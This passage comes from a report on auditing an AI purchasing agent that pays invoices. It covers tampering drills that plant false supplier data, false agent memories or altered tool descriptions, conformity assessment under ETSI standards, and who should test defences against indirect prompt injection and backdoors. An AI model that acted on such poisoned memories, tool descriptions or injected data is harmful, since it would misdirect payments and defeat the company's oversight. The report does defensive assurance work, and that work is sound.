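*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) observes that lasting defences tend to depend on things an attacker can't easily change, such as where information came from. Once information is labelled by origin, attackers may find it easier to target the clerk who approves exceptions, but neither Louck nor Motwani tested their defences with real users.

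### Tampering drills and ownership checks

A company can test its staff and software together with a drill. The auditor and the finance director secretly change one supplier's account number in the registry to that of an account the company owns. They record how long it takes for someone to notice, for the agent to stop paying that supplier, for staff to find every affected item, and for the correct number to be restored. They also make sure the real supplier gets paid on time.

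The time to discovery shows roughly how much a real change could cost. If the supplier sends 24 invoices a year and nobody notices the change for 15 days, the company should expect about one wrong payment:

$$24 \times \frac{15}{365} \approx 1$$

Later drills could plant a false note in the agent's memory or change a tool description. The auditor should vary the date and the item, since staff who expect a drill will look more carefully than usual. Detecting the change in five out of five drills is encouraging, but by the formula for zero misses, as many as 43% of changes could still go unnoticed. Drills are most useful for exposing problems, such as an alert sent to someone who left the company last year.

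ETSI requires a recovery plan but doesn't specify how to test it. A drill is a good test because it produces recovery times that the board can compare from year to year.

An ownership check takes less work. The auditor picks 20 items that the agent read last month and asks who is responsible for each one. The sample should come from the agent's log, because the company's responsibility table may omit some items. The auditor should then ask those people whether they know about the duty and who does it when they are away.

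People given a responsibility also need the means to carry it out. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department, explains how a code for developers of general-purpose AI models divides responsibility for the most serious risks into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Developers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code isn't written for a company that pays invoices, but the auditor could apply the same test to the accounts manager, who can't look after the agent's notes without access to them.

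### What compliance evidence shows

*Conformity assessment* means demonstrating that something meets specified requirements. *European Standards and conformity assessment*, from the European standards body CEN, divides it into choosing what to examine, gathering evidence, reviewing the evidence, making a decision and issuing a statement. A companion document, ETSI TS 104 216, gives guidance on assessing conformity with ETSI EN 304 223.

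That document was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov. If a vendor says that an assessor has used it, the auditor should ask for the version and date, and for the evidence behind each decision. Some of the standard's requirements are easy to assess, such as whether a developer released hashes for its model's components. Others depend much more on the assessor's judgment, such as whether a system can withstand adversarial attacks. Two assessors could reach different conclusions on that requirement if they tried different attacks.

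An assessment can also go out of date quickly. When ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 008, a separate specification for continuous assessment, it said that point-in-time audits are no longer sufficient for AI systems that change through updates and retraining. The purchasing agent's notes and supplier registry can change every day, so a certificate from last spring is little evidence of what they contain now.

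A more basic objection is that compliance evidence shows that a company followed a process, not that the process protects anyone. The purchasing company could have a complete inventory, detailed logs and a tested recovery plan, and still pay a forged invoice. That possibility is at odds with committee chair Scott Cadzow's statement, at the launch of EN 304 223, that organisations could have "full confidence" in AI systems that are "secure by design" (ETSI, 2026).

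A good process can fill gaps left by attack tests. A test covers certain attacks on one version of the agent, while a rule requiring someone to phone the supplier also applies to attacks nobody has thought of. The process also determines whether anyone repeats the tests after the vendor changes the model.

Compliance evidence is worth asking for, but it doesn't justify full confidence. A phone call to confirm a change of bank account protects the company only if someone makes it. An auditor can check this by choosing 20 recent changes and comparing the company's call records with those of its phone provider. The board should treat a certificate as evidence that the company is organised to find and fix problems, and use tests and drills to judge how often it succeeds.

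### Who should run the tests

Developers should test their own systems first, because they know how the systems work and can fix what they find. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google used adaptive attacks to test defences and train its Gemini models. But people who overlook a weakness when they design a control can easily overlook it again when they design the test. Developers may also have a financial interest in a good result.

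Since ETSI's standard doesn't require independent testers, the company has to set its own conditions. The tester should not have built, sold or repaired the controls, and should be free to choose the attacks. The tester's fee shouldn't depend on the result, and the full report should go to the board as well as to the project team. The company should tell the tester how the controls work, because a real attacker might learn this from a former employee, and withholding it would make the test easier to pass.

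Outside assessors are becoming easier to find. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers how government could support a high-quality market for their services. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports that BSI, the British standards body, has introduced several schemes, including one for language model performance. A board that buys such an assessment should check whether it covers the supplier registry and the agent's notes, since a model can perform well and still act on false data.

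Much of the published evidence on protecting an agent's data comes from people testing their own work.

| Result | Who ran the test | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Louck's rule based on origin labels | Its designer | Louck also wrote the benchmark and the versions of rival defences; the rule stopped four published attacks too, but Louck had recreated them |
| The Aegis screening pipeline | Karunanidhi, whose company makes it | The main finding is unfavourable to the product, which makes it more credible |
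| Microsoft's backdoor scanner and its FIDES system | Microsoft | The scanner's announcement gives no error rates |
| The log of safety steps, and the methods for repairing memory | Their designers | The repair tests relied on complete records or told the method which memories were faulty |
| Progent | Narisetty and colleagues, who did not design it | They work for a security company that builds tools on the same principle |
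| Enforced origin labels | Motwani, who claims no new defence | Motwani wrote both the tasks and the version of the defence tested |
| The 12 defences that adaptive attacks defeated | Nasr and colleagues | Five of the 14 authors also helped design CaMeL, a different kind of defence that was not among the 12 |

The results may still be correct. Several of the researchers have released their code, so an outside tester can repeat the work. ETSI already requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. The purchasing company could have an independent tester repeat the tests on the company's own agent and invoices, and add attacks the researchers did not try.
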